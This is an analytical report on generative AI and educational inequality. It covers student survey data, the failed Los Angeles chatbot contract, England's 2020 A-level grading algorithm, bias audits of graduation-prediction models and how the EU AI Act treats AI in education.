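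Teachers may also overestimate cheating, but Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) doesn't show that they do. It found that 40% of teachers with AI-using students thought those students had submitted an AI-written paper, while 19% of AI-using students admitted to doing so, and it concluded that the teachers' view was largely unfounded. The two figures don't conflict, because a teacher is right if even one student has cheated, and if 19% of AI users have, most teachers with a full timetable probably teach several of them. The students' figure may also be too low, since people tend to under-report cheating.

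### Devices, paid accounts and monitoring

Richer parents are more likely to say their child has used AI. In the 2025 survey, 81% of parents with household incomes of at least $100,000 said so, compared with 72% of those earning between $50,000 and $100,000 and 58% of those earning less. Rural parents reported less use (64%) than suburban or urban ones (71% and 72%). Parents may not know what their children do, and half of all parents in the survey were unaware or unsure that their child's school monitored students online. Richer parents, who use AI more themselves, may be better at noticing when their children use it. The report doesn't break down the students' own answers by income, so they can't be used to check this.

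Paid accounts are another possible source of inequality because they offer stronger models and allow more use. At Middlebury, 88% of AI users had the free version of ChatGPT and about 13% had the paid one, which typically cost $20 a month at the time. At the Norwegian business school, 23% of men and 11% of women paid for an account. Tuition there is free, and all the students follow the same programme, so differences in courses can't explain the gap. Carvajal and colleagues found that paying was linked to persistence and to the belief that AI could improve grades.

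An institution can pay for every student's access, as Harvard Business School did, but this doesn't remove every difference in use. Middlebury already offered premium AI tools, but only 10% of its students knew about them. Telling the other 90% would cost very little. In schools, three-quarters of American principals have no licence for an AI tutor, so their students are left with whatever free tool they find.

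Students who depend on a school laptop also give up some privacy. Almost nine in ten teachers and students said their school monitored what students did online. Monitoring software can record searches, emails and what is on the screen, sometimes live. Among teachers whose schools monitored students, 90% said the monitoring covered school-issued devices and 29% said it covered students' own devices. In 39% of cases, it continued outside school hours.

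If two students ask a chatbot to write the same paragraph at home, one on her own laptop and the other on a school laptop, the school usually can't see her request, but its software may record his. He would then be more likely to be caught, even if the rule were equally strict and the software equally accurate for both. The software may also record harmless private conversations. About 31% of students who talk to AI for personal reasons do so on a device or program from their school.

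However, students whose schools monitored personal devices were more likely than those whose schools monitored school-issued devices to report most of the consequences the survey asked about, such as being contacted by the police, either for themselves or for someone they knew. They were not more likely to report trouble over what a student was doing online. The two groups overlap, because a school can monitor both kinds of device. Schools that monitor personal phones and laptops are probably the strictest, so the result reflects differences between schools more than between devices. The comparison doesn't show whether students with school laptops get caught more often than others at the same school.

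### What usage records add

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, while software logs record what students actually do. Companies report good results for students who use their maths practice programs for the recommended time, but only about one student in twenty does so. Laurence Holt called this the "5 percent problem" in a 2024 article in the magazine Education Next, and argued that the programs may bring the most benefit to children who need the least help.

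A program can work well for regular users and still add little to a school's average. If it raises scores by 0.25 SD for 5% of students and does nothing for the others, the average gain is 0.0125 SD. If 8% of students from richer families and 3% of those from poorer families use it enough, the average gains are 0.02 SD and 0.0075 SD, so the gap widens by only about 0.01 SD. Low use therefore limits both the benefit and the harm. But it becomes a serious source of inequality if a school relies on the program in place of a teacher, because 92% of the richer students and 97% of the poorer ones then get neither a teacher nor any gain from the program.

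The pattern is different for general chatbots. At Middlebury, students with below-median first-year grades were more likely to use AI at least a few times a month (69% against 54%). So the students who would probably ignore a maths program are among the most frequent users of a chatbot, which answers their question without making them work through the next exercise. More use could help weaker students catch up if they ask for explanations, or leave them further behind if they ask for answers, and they probably ask for both. Among Middlebury's AI users, 85% used it to explain concepts and 79% to summarise texts, which most people in a separate survey regarded as letting AI do the work.

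Researchers can check such answers against logs from AI companies and universities. Contractor and Reyes note that the tasks students reported were similar to those in records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and in ChatGPT logs from another American university. This similarity makes the answers about tasks more believable, but it can't confirm how often each student did those tasks or whether weaker students used AI differently from stronger ones.

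Web traffic records support the surveys' findings on gender. Poets&Quants (2026) describes a synthesis by Cranney, Delecourt and Koning of 76 sources covering more than 100 countries, in which 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women had adopted generative AI. The relative gap has narrowed but has stayed at around 16% since early 2025. Women also spent less time than men on the ten most-visited AI sites. These data cover adults in general as well as students, so they can't show whether rules in schools and colleges contribute to the gap.

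Race is harder to study in samples of this size. At Middlebury, 92% of Black students used AI, compared with 81% of white students. But only about 23 of the 634 students in the analysis (3.6%) were Black, so one or two different answers would move the 92% figure by several points.

### Differences in use and their causes

Most of these figures describe who does what, and usually have more than one possible explanation. In a report subtitled "Schools' Embrace of AI Connected to Increased Risks to Students", Laird and colleagues found that teachers who used AI in many ways were more likely than those who used it in few to report a large data breach at their school (28% against 18%). The first group was also more likely to report at least one of three problems with AI (38% against 10%): a tool that didn't work as described, unfair treatment of students or damage to the community's trust. But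 teachers who use AI in more ways have more opportunities to see it fail, and schools with many online systems are easier to break into, whether or not any of those systems use AI.

The link between support and poverty could have other causes. A poor district may train fewer teachers because it lacks time and money, or because its leaders have put reading or attendance first. More resources would close the gap in the first case, but in the second, closing it could take staff away from something more useful. Campos and Singleton found that district size matches part of the pattern, but they ran their survey only once, so it can't show what would happen if a small district shared purchasing and training with its neighbours.

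Logs have a similar weakness, though they measure use more accurately. The one student in twenty who does thirty minutes of maths practice every week is probably more motivated, or has a parent who insists on it, and might have improved without the program. Comparing that student with the other nineteen attributes the effect of motivation to the software. Logs also miss AI use outside the school's systems. If a student has a school laptop and a private ChatGPT account, the school's records will show little AI use, whereas they will show all the AI use of a student who has only the laptop.

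Colleges and districts could answer several of these questions with inexpensive experiments. A college could randomly choose which sections of a large course ban AI and which allow it, then compare men's and women's marks on the same supervised exam. A district could offer half its schools a reminder system or a supervised practice period and see whether the students who had ignored the maths program begin to use it, and whether their scores rise.

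## Case histories of buying systems and replacing exams

Surveys can count the schools that have an AI licence or policy, but they don't record how each school got one. A case history follows one decision from start to finish, so it can show a mechanism at work, though not how common it is, because people mostly write up the cases that went badly wrong. Two of the best documented cases are a chatbot that the Los Angeles school district switched off within months of its launch and the formula that replaced England's exams in 2020.

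### How a district buys an AI product

A district buying an AI system usually decides what it needs, invites companies to bid, checks their claims, signs a contract and, when the contract runs out, decides whether to renew it. Small or poor districts can lose out at each step.

Teachers know best where their students get stuck, but districts often choose products without them. For *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec interviewed 23 educators and six makers of educational software between November 2023 and February 2024 about tools built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Several educators felt shut out of their school's or district's purchasing decisions. One warned that teachers who aren't convinced by a tool won't use it properly. In the calculation with schools A and B, that would lower the share of flags acted on.

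Price matters most when companies bid. One teacher complained that many companies sell only to whole schools or districts, so a teacher whose district can't pay can't buy the tool for one class. "Well-off districts are gonna pay for this stuff and struggling districts aren't," the teacher said.

Checking the bidders' claims takes staff time and, as with training, large districts can spread the cost over more students. If a privacy and evidence review costs $4,000, that is $20 per student in a district of 200 students and 4 cents in a district of 100,000. An educator told Harvey and colleagues that getting a tool vetted by the state cost a lot, and that the school had lost tools its students enjoyed because they hadn't been vetted.

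Even a district that has the staff may find little evidence to check. Gaines (2026) reported in *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy* that research on how AI helps students is extremely limited. The software makers in the interviews mostly relied on users' opinions to judge whether their products helped. One was planning to compare the results of students with and without its chatbot. Another collected data to check that its tool helped different groups equally, but two deliberately limited their access to student data because they didn't want to seem "creepy". Those two probably couldn't tell a district whether their products worked for English learners. Teachers also learn about AI partly from training sessions that vendors sponsor.

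A school board can also buy an AI tool without realizing it. San Diego's board unanimously approved, without discussion, a broad contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin that included a tool for suggesting grades on students' writing. The Markup (2024) reported that no one on the board seemed to have known about the tool. This came out only after a teacher told reporters that it saved her time but sometimes gave the wrong grade.

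Bargaining power matters when a school system signs a contract and again at renewal, when staff have built their work around the product. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 even Los Angeles was reviewing an ultimatum from Google, which had said that schools could keep its search engine only if they opted in to its AI. A district with 500 students has far less to bargain with. Nevada's vendor keeps its formula for identifying at-risk students secret, even though its customer is a whole state.

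The interviews are evidence that these obstacles exist, but not of how much they widen gaps. Five of the 23 educators raised the cost of AI as a source of inequality without being asked. None of the software makers did, and neither group described a way of reducing it. Harvey and colleagues recruited people mainly through professional networks, and most of the educators already liked language models, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The researchers also didn't compare what rich and poor districts pay.

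To address the vetting problem, the study mainly recommends that regulators review products centrally and publish the results. That would help small districts most, since one review could serve all of the more than 13,000 US districts. Harvey and colleagues also want districts to ask teachers before buying a tool, and not to penalise those who choose not to use it.

### The Los Angeles chatbot

The Los Angeles Unified School District has the lawyers, staff and buying power that small districts lack, as well as its own inspector general. In February 2023 it sought bids to build a chatbot called Ed, according to Education Week (2024). In June its board approved a $6.2 million contract with AllHere, a small Boston company, for an initial two years with options to extend. LA School Report noted that AllHere's other contracts were much smaller, including one with a Texas district that paid $49,390.

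Joanna Smith-Griffin, a former teacher, founded AllHere in 2016 to reduce student absences. Ed was far more ambitious. The district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, presented it as a personal assistant that would answer families' questions about grades and tests in several languages and help students improve their work. About 1,000 students tried it before the public launch in March 2024, and the district then offered it to 55,000 more at selected schools. The district planned to include every student by the start of the next school year.

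Three months after the launch, AllHere announced that Smith-Griffin had left and that it had furloughed most of its staff. The district took Ed offline because the company had nobody left to supervise it, according to LA School Report. The district had paid about $3 million by then. It said it had still achieved its goal of developing a product with individual learning plans, "regardless of the outcome with AllHere", the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

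A former AllHere engineer, Chris Whiteley, told the district's inspector general that the company had taken shortcuts with student data. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported Carvalho's reply that, if this was true, the company had broken its contract, which specifically prohibited such shortcuts. But a privacy clause does little unless someone at the district checks whether the company follows it, and a small district is even less likely to have an engineer who can.

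AllHere filed for liquidation on 13 August 2024 with liabilities of $1.75 million, according to *Schools Chatbot Co. Seeks Liquidation Amid Data Concerns* (Russ, 2024). The company's largest creditor was Debra Kerr, a saleswoman who said it owed her a commission of $630,000, about a tenth of the Los Angeles contract's value, for helping to close the deal.

On 19 November 2024 federal agents arrested Smith-Griffin. Prosecutors in New York charged her with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). They accuse her of cheating investors, not the school district. According to the indictment, she told investors the company had earned about $3.7 million in a year when it had earned $11,000, and claimed contracts with New York City and Atlanta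 that didn't exist, as Keierleber (2024) reported in *Feds Charge Once-Lauded AllHere AI Founder in $10M Scheme to Defraud Investors*. AllHere never had more than 31 customers. The charges carry a combined maximum of 42 years in prison. In April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, the latest development listed on Law360's page for *USA v. Smith-Grffin*.

The investigation reached the district on 25 February 2026, when the FBI searched Carvalho's home and the district's headquarters, as well as a property near Miami that the Miami Herald reported was Kerr's. The board put Carvalho on paid leave two days later, and he resigned on 21 June. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had charged neither him nor Kerr when he left (Blume 2026, *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation*). Kerr had known Carvalho since he ran Miami's schools, and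 her son, who worked for AllHere, had pitched its technology to Los Angeles school leaders. Carvalho has denied being personally involved in choosing the company (Ding and Watson 2026, *2 years after $3 million deal with bankrupt chatbot firm*).

Outsiders cannot yet judge how well the district checked AllHere. The district called its bidding process "rigorous and competitive", according to LAist. In September 2024 The 74, an education news site, asked for the competing bids and the district's evaluation of AllHere. Seventeen months later, the district's legal office wrote to ask whether The 74 still wanted them, LA School Report noted. Carvalho had promised a task force to examine what went wrong, but by March 2026 the task force had made no public announcements.

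*Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports experts' advice that districts involve several people in vetting, distrust word-of-mouth recommendations and test a product with a small group first. Los Angeles did run a small test. A test with students can show whether a chatbot works, but it can't show whether its maker is about to run out of money. To check that, the district would have had to ask for audited accounts and call other customers. Any district can make those calls, but a small one has less power to insist on seeing the accounts.

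### Whether poorer students lost most

There is little evidence that Ed's failure hurt disadvantaged students in particular. The most direct argument that it did is in a student opinion column, Daily Bruin's *LAUSD's AI misstep shows what happens when technology comes before students* (2026). It points out that in three-quarters of the district's schools, at least 80% of students are from low-income families, and argues that the money should have been spent on their needs. The column uses the contract's full value of $6 million, but the district paid about half of that, or roughly $6 to $8 per student. The amount paid is about 0.5% of the $600 million that the column says the district budgets for staff and resources at its highest-need schools.

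Most of the district's students are poor, so most of the students who bore the loss were poor too. That could slightly widen the gap between Los Angeles and richer districts nearby, but it doesn't show that poorer students in Los Angeles lost more than their better-off classmates. The district wouldn't say how many people had used Ed, so there are no figures by income or language either. If Ed had worked, families who don't speak English might have gained the most from a service in several languages, but that missed benefit is hard to measure.

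The Los Angeles case is better evidence of how a school system can waste money on AI, however good the model is. The district paid for a product that depended on one fragile company, and it lost the service when the company ran out of money. A poor district could suffer the same loss and would find it harder to replace the money.

### Donations and vendors' promises

Donors can pay for products that poor districts can't afford. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced $1 billion for AI tools, including $400 million for education in the United States and abroad. Lake (2026) reports in *The Gates Foundation is spending $400 million on AI in schools* that teachers warned the money could widen the divide it is meant to close.

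One of the teachers' concerns is that schools also need money to train staff. The difference between schools A and B came mostly from use, follow-up and the quality of help, so a free licence alone would do little for B. A principal with 21 years in education told Lake that AI was a useful start for planning lessons, but that she still had to check that it was accurate and set the right level of challenge. This checking will be harder for schools with inexperienced or overstretched teachers.

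The foundation's plans address part of this concern. A spokesperson said it would test tools in schools with many low-income students, combine them with teacher training and have independent researchers evaluate them before expanding their use. These conditions are better than those in most school purchases, and the evaluations would give small districts evidence they could use for free. But if the donation ends and districts have to pay for the training themselves, the poorest schools are the most likely to drop it. Even if all $400 million went to American public schools, it would be a one-time sum of about $8 per student. The evaluations will therefore matter more than the number of licences, provided they report results separately for poorer and better-off students and continue after the extra support ends.

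In September 2026 Microsoft agreed to ten standards drawn up by the American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest US teachers' union. Districts can add them to their existing contracts. According to *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (Keierleber, 2026), the standards ban the use of student data to train AI models, prohibit chatbots designed to create emotional attachment and require the company to report a data breach within 72 hours. If the company breaks them, a district can end its contract and seek damages. Anthropic has since adopted the standards as well.

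Standard terms could narrow the gap in bargaining power, because a district without a lawyer gets the same protection as one with a legal department. But districts have to ask for them, and those with staff who follow such announcements are likely to ask first. By December 2026, about two dozen of more than 13,000 districts had expressed interest. The terms that Keierleber describes also concern privacy and safety, and wouldn't help a district find out whether a product improves learning. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium on AI in the city's classrooms, called the terms "a giant nothingburger" and thought they failed to address AI's effects on children's learning and well-being.

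Google, the largest supplier of educational technology to American schools, has been in dispute with districts over its AI. After the company issued an ultimatum about its search engine, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate.

Some districts, including Los Angeles, have stopped students from using AI. New York City paused generative AI for nearly 600,000 students up to eighth grade in September 2026. A pause keeps a district from making a bad purchase, but it can also keep students from getting useful help. The opinion article *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* (Casap, 2026) argues that blanket bans could deprive children of early help with reading. New Mexico has been under a court order since 2018 to improve results for its most underserved students, and in 2025 it turned to an AI reading test to help. If the test finds struggling readers whom teachers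 would have missed, a ban would hurt those students most, but it would do little harm if teachers would have found them anyway.

### England's 2020 A-levels

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. They included A-levels, which students take at about 18 and which largely decide their university places. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years as far as possible. For each subject, Ofqual asked schools to submit the grade that teachers thought each student would have got and to rank the students from strongest to weakest.

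Ofqual then used a statistical formula to decide how many of each grade a school should get. For a given grade, or that grade and above, the school's share was

c + r(q − p)

where c is the share of the school's students who got it in that subject over the previous three years. The share that students like this year's would be expected to get, based on their exam results at 16, is q, and p is the same figure for the school's earlier students. The proportion of students whose earlier results Ofqual could find is r.

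Suppose 25% of a school's history students got an A or above in earlier years. This year's group did slightly better at 16 than earlier groups, so q is 30% and p is 27%, and Ofqual has everyone's earlier results. The school's share this year is then 25 + 30 − 27 = 28%. In a group of 25 students, the top seven in the teachers' ranking get an A or above, whatever grades the teachers proposed.

The formula doesn't work for very small groups. If three students took German last year and four are taking it now, the school's past results are almost no guide to this year's grades. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades unchanged for groups of about five or fewer, and a mixture of the teachers' grades and the formula for groups of up to about 15. Larger groups got their grades from the formula alone.

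This rule made statistical sense, but teachers' grades were generous. Teachers would have given an A or above in about 38% of cases, compared with 25% in the 2019 exams. So students in tiny groups kept generous grades that students in large groups often lost. Private schools benefited more because they tend to teach smaller groups and offer more subjects that few students take.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of grades at private schools and 4% at state schools come from tiny groups, and that teachers give an A or above 12 percentage points more often than the formula would. The rule of using teachers' grades for tiny groups would then raise the share of grades at A or above by 2.4 points at private schools and about 0.5 points at state schools, even if the formula treats every school identically.

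Ofqual's interim report, which it published with the results on 13 August 2020, shows how the share of grades at A or above changed at each type of school:

| Type of school | Rise since 2019 |
| --- | --- |
| Private schools | 4.7 points |
| Comprehensives (state schools that don't select students by ability) | 2.0 points |
| Selective state schools | 1.2 points |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 0.3 points |

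Private schools' share rose from 43.9% to 48.6%, and the comprehensives' share rose from 19.8% to 21.8%. Each grew by about a tenth of its starting level, so comparing them doesn't prove that the rule was responsible. The other two rows are better evidence. Selective state schools also have many high-achieving students but usually teach them in larger groups, and they gained about a quarter as much as private schools. Colleges, which tend to have the largest groups of all, gained almost nothing. We would expect this pattern if group size mattered more than the students' ability.

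The formula was unfair in a different way to unusually strong students at schools with weak records. If nobody at a school had got the top grade in a subject for three years, an outstanding student there had little chance of getting it. That fault in the model doesn't explain why private schools gained so much more than selective state schools. The most likely cause is the rule on small groups. Ofqual could have reduced the advantage by lowering small groups' grades by the average amount by which teachers had overgraded, though that would have been a crude correction for four or five students.

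About 39% of the calculated grades were lower than the ones teachers had proposed, most of them by one grade. Students protested, and many lost university offers. On 17 August the government and Ofqual reversed their decision and gave each student the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one.

The reversal ended the special treatment of small groups, because everyone now kept their teachers' grades, but it did not narrow the gap in top grades. About 61% of grades at private schools were now an A or above, compared with about 33% at comprehensives. This gap of 28 percentage points was up from 24 in 2019 and 27 under the formula and the small-group rule.

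Further down the grade scale, the gap between richer and poorer students was smaller under teachers' grades than under Ofqual's process. Teachers had proposed a C or above for 85.0% of entries from the poorest group of students and 89.3% from the richest. Ofqual's process cut these shares to 74.6% and 81.0%, widening the gap from 4.3 to 6.4 percentage points. The reversal largely undid this widening.

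## What a model audit covers and what it misses

An auditor can test a predictive model without visiting a school. The auditor needs past students' records, the model's prediction for each student, what later happened to them and the groups they belong to, but not the model's formula. A state that holds the scores and the graduation records could therefore audit even a vendor's secret model, such as Nevada's.

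### An audit of college-success predictions

Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, audited models of the kind American colleges use to predict who will finish a degree. They began with a national dataset of 15,244 students who were in tenth grade in 2002, and kept those who attended a four-year college. The models predicted whether a student would have a bachelor's degree eight years after the expected end of high school, using 27 inputs that included grades, family background, demographics and facts about the student's high school.

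The researchers trained four common types of model on 80% of the students and tested them on the other 20%, because a model can look accurate on students it has already learned from. They repeated this with 30 random splits and averaged the results. The models were right about 77% of the time, and the type of model made little difference. The researchers then sorted the errors by group. The first three rows below come from the paper, and the last two follow from them.

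| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earned a degree | 56% | 63% | 72% | 73% |
| Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | 19% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed | 33% | 28% | 65% | 73% |
| All predictions that were right | 75% | 76% | 73% | 76% |
| Failure predictions that were wrong | 26% | 34% | 47% | 37% |

The models that Gándara and colleagues studied made about the same share of correct predictions for every racial and ethnic group. (Slightly different error rates in a later article by two of the researchers would put that share between 72% and 77%, with Black students lowest.) Gándara and colleagues describe the models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, which is true among students who graduated. Among those who didn't, the models were correct far more often for Black and Hispanic students. The groups therefore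 differ mainly in the direction of the errors, which still counts as model bias. Some of this difference would appear in any calibrated model, because the groups graduate at different rates.

Whether these errors hurt students depends on how a college uses the predictions. If it used them for admissions, it would turn away about a fifth of the Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated, compared with 12% of the White applicants who would have. If it used them to offer tutoring, it would reach 67% of the Black students who needed help and 35% of the White students who did, which could narrow the gap. The audit results would be the same in both cases. Gándara and colleagues make this point and add that staff might still come to see the flagged students as less capable.

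### Correcting the bias

The last step was to try four standard corrections. None removed the differences completely:

- Giving more weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups made little difference.
- Altering inputs such as native language, so that they revealed less about race, helped Black students most.
- Building a fairness limit into the training worked best overall and cost only a point or two of accuracy.
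- Training a second model to adjust the first reduced the error gaps, but the results varied more from one split to the next.

The second model also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. This is surprising because fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy, so someone should reproduce the result before a college relies on it.

Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, report that corrections during training cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from 21% to about 2%. A model could do this by predicting success for nearly every Hispanic student, but it would then identify few of those who need help. The article doesn't report how often the corrected model wrongly predicts success, so a college would have to check that before using it to decide who gets tutoring.

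The students in this audit left high school around 2004, and the researchers built the models themselves, so the error rates may not match those of products sold today. But most of the earlier studies they review also found that models wrongly predicted failure more often for students from racial minorities.

Newer audits cover the language models that mark essays. Warr and Heath (2025) reviewed studies that gave a model the same essay several times and changed only the description of the student. The models gave lower scores when the description mentioned an "inner-city school" or a liking for rap music. This is clearer evidence of bias than the graduation study's, because the essays were identical and no difference in real results could explain the scores.

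### The claim that an audit of the model isn't enough

Critics of relying on model audits argue that a student's results depend on whether staff use the output, what they do about it and whether that helps. These steps can differ between groups, and the model's outputs don't show those differences. An audit of the outputs alone would therefore miss much of the harm.

There is strong evidence that the results of early warning systems depend on more than the model's output. In Guatemala, adding a list that could identify most future dropouts to a half-day of staff training had no detectable extra effect. This is less true when the output is itself the decision. The New York colleges sent the algorithm's placements straight to students, and Nevada pays schools according to a score, so a model's errors cause harm more directly. A model audit covers more of the harm in these cases, though it still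 doesn't examine who chose the cut-off or why.

Differences between groups in use, action and effect vary from place to place. High-poverty American districts were much less likely than low-poverty ones to have trained their teachers in AI. But household income made practically no difference to which Wisconsin districts logged in, and in Denmark better information for teachers, together with extra lessons, helped the children of less-educated parents most. The steps around the model are therefore worth checking, without assuming that they widen gaps.

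The strongest claim is that outputs don't reveal these steps. In the invented example, school A gained seven times as much as school B from the same model. Adding the students' later results doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a model gives students in two groups a 60% chance of graduating, and 60% of the first group and 70% of the second graduate. The model may have underrated the second group, or it may have been right about both, and the second group's schools used the flags to help another tenth of their students graduate. An auditor with only scores and results can't tell which. If the help was the reason, "correcting" the model would raise the second group's scores and take flags away from the students the help was reaching.

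The claim that much of the harm comes from outside the model is harder to support, because none of the trials of placement and warning systems separated the part of a gap due to model bias from the part due to everything else. Sometimes the model audit alone is enough. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, argue for studying users as well, but accept that auditors may stop at the technical results when these already amount to serious harm. A grader that marks down an essay because its writer went to an inner-city school is one example.

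### Cost, blame and older failings

A model audit takes little work if the records exist. Gándara and colleagues used a public dataset, and two researchers offer colleges a free tool for similar tests. Watching what schools do takes far more time. A recent study of three English schools took 180 days of visits, and the same effort per school in a district with 50 schools would take 3,000. An authority can reduce the work by visiting only a few schools and starting with records it already holds, such as log-ins and graduation results. This works for a state or a large district, but a small district may have too few students for any statistical comparison, including a model audit. In the college study, the gaps for smaller racial groups varied much more from one split of the data to another than those for larger groups.

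Blame is also harder to assign when the harm comes from several small shortfalls. A biased model has an owner who can fix it, but here the vendor can blame the teachers, the teachers their timetable and the district its budget. Measuring each step separately helps, because a low log-in rate is the district's responsibility and a misleading default colour is the vendor's. But the effects of the steps multiply, so blame can't be divided neatly. At school B, matching school A's use and follow-up would add 3.6 graduates and matching its quality of help would add 1.4, a total of 5. Doing both would add 8.6. The other 3.6 depend on both improvements, so no single party is responsible for them.

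Schools' failings are also much older than AI. B had weaker follow-up and less effective help before anyone bought a model, so it seems unfair to blame the software for that. Amplification avoids this problem because it measures only what the system adds to the gap, which is 8.6 graduates in the example. The objection is valid against any audit that doesn't estimate the gap without the system. It also affects the choice of remedy, since a district that is short of counsellors needs counsellors more than it needs an audit.

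### Four ways to look further

A socio-technical audit also tests what people and institutions do with a model's outputs. Researchers do this in several ways, each covering different steps.

| Method | What it observes | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model audit | Which students the model finds and misses | Past scores, results and group membership |
| Audit inside a school ethnography | The display, how people use it and what staff do next | Accounts on the software, weeks in the school, consent |
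| User-side experiment | How people act when the display changes | Permission to change what randomly chosen users see |
| Comparison at the cut-off | The combined effect of the flag and the help | Exact scores, the cut-off and results for thousands of students close to it |
| Override log | Whose outputs staff accept or change | Every output, every decision and a check on who was right |

### Inside three English schools

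*Uncovering Edtech's Embedded Values* (Couceiro, Eynon and Hakimi, 2026) proposes making such audits part of ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time in a place to understand its daily life. For the project, one researcher spent 10 to 14 weeks in each of three secondary schools. She worked through the most widely used software as a manager, a teacher and a student would, and noted what came first on each screen. She also carried out 173 classroom observations and interviewed 42 teachers, 67 students and 18 parents.

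The researchers' example is a maths homework platform they call Strobe Maths. It builds a profile of each student's pace and accuracy and picks questions to suit. The centre of the teacher's first screen shows how many students have finished their homework. The next screen lists students from least to most homework completed, with the time each spent. Teachers could also look up which questions a student got wrong, but at all three schools they said they didn't have time.

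The three schools used the same table differently. Draymoor Academy, in a very poor area, showed it to the whole class and gave detentions for doing too little work or spending too little time. A 12-year-old there complained that a student could spend 40 minutes, get 20% and avoid detention, while she spent 12 minutes, got 90% and was given one. At Hawthorne Park, the best-resourced school, students caught up in a lunchtime club where they could eat and talk. At Milborough High, teachers picked three students a week from the top of the list and spoke to them at the teacher's desk.

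Students at all three schools found ways to finish without learning the maths. Some guessed until an answer was right, some paid classmates between £1 and £5, and some used apps that solve a question from a photo. One girl said an app cut her homework from an hour and a half to half an hour. The platform can't detect this, so it treats the answers as the student's own and sets harder questions, which makes the app more tempting. A model audit based on the platform's records would also treat those answers as the student's own.

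Two settings show most clearly how the surroundings matter. Each day, Draymoor sent about 70 students who had broken its behaviour rules to a room that held 27. Each seat had a device, but fewer than a fifth of the students were using the learning software at any one time, and there weren't enough staff to help those who got stuck. Milborough used the platform in support rooms for students who had special needs or were learning English, often with an assistant nearby. One boy there sometimes googled the answers, but talked the questions through when an assistant sat with him.

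Couceiro and colleagues conclude that the platform's emphasis on completion, time and punctuality harms disadvantaged students most and deepens existing inequality. They show convincingly how this could happen, but not whether it did, because they don't compare the groups' maths results or look at similar schools that set homework on paper. Many of the students in Draymoor's room might have struggled there with any materials. One teacher's evidence that the platform worked was a graph showing that students who finished more assignments got better mock exam grades, but keen students would probably do well at both anyway.

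### Experiments on users, cut-offs and logs

Lam and colleagues designed a way to audit systems by experimenting on users. They tried it on online advertising, with 244 paid volunteers who installed a browser extension. In the first week, the extension recorded the adverts each person saw. In the second, the researchers paired people at random and swapped their adverts. People responded better to their own adverts throughout, but they liked their partner's adverts more after seeing them for a week. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) used the same approach to compare two versions of the Twitter/X timeline.

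A district could adapt the design to test an early warning system. It might show half its counsellors a red label and the other half a list of missed assignments for the same students, then compare which students each half called. The vendor wouldn't have to co-operate, because the extension changes the page inside the user's browser. The advertising result also suggests running the test for more than a week, since people's responses change as they get used to a display. The ethical limits are tighter in schools. Lam and colleagues note that journalists studying risk scores in court couldn't have made judges rule with different algorithms. Hiding a warning about a struggling student raises a similar problem, but changing its wording raises a much smaller one.

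Comparing students just above and below the cut-off, the method used on Wisconsin's labels, harms nobody because it uses existing records, but it needs many students. With 1,888 students close to the cut-off, the Wisconsin study could reliably detect only effects of about 7 percentage points or more. Detecting an effect of 3.5 points would take about 7,500 students, and detecting a 3.5-point difference between the effects on two equal-sized groups would take about 30,000, which few school systems could supply. The method also can't distinguish a useless label from a useful one followed by ineffective help.

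Override logs fill part of that gap. Suppose an automated grader marks 100 essays too harshly in each of two groups, and teachers raise 60 of the marks in one group and 40 in the other. The grader has treated the groups alike, but 40 students in the first group and 60 in the second still have marks that are too low. The log would record the different correction rates, but not whether the corrections were right. To check that, a second teacher would have to re-mark a sample without seeing the names or the first marks. Missing records of this kind limited the study of advisers at Georgia State University.

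### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, classifies some uses of AI in education as "high-risk" and attaches duties to them. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list of these uses as amended in 2026. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*.

| High-risk use | Example that counts | Example that doesn't |
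| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding admission or assigning students | Software that assigns children to public schools | A chatbot that answers questions about admission |
| Evaluating what students have learned | Grading that counts towards a final mark | A language app that students choose to use |
| Judging what level of education a student should get | A tool that recommends beginner, intermediate or advanced classes | Course suggestions made only to the student |
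| Detecting forbidden behaviour in tests | Software that watches students during an online exam | A plagiarism check on homework |

The Act also bans systems that infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. College placement software like New York's would be high-risk. Software that detects AI-written homework probably wouldn't be, if the reasoning about plagiarism checks also applies to it, even though a false accusation can seriously harm a student.

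The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) don't include early warning systems in their examples of systems that are or aren't high-risk. They explain that a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles students, meaning that it automatically evaluates or predicts things about them. Dropout prediction plainly does that, but profiling only removes the exemptions for minor tasks. The system still has to fit one of the four listed uses, and a score that leads to tutoring doesn't clearly decide anyone's level of education. The Commission places a learning aid for neurodivergent students outside the list because teachers use its output for support and not for grades, and a vendor of dropout scores could argue the same.

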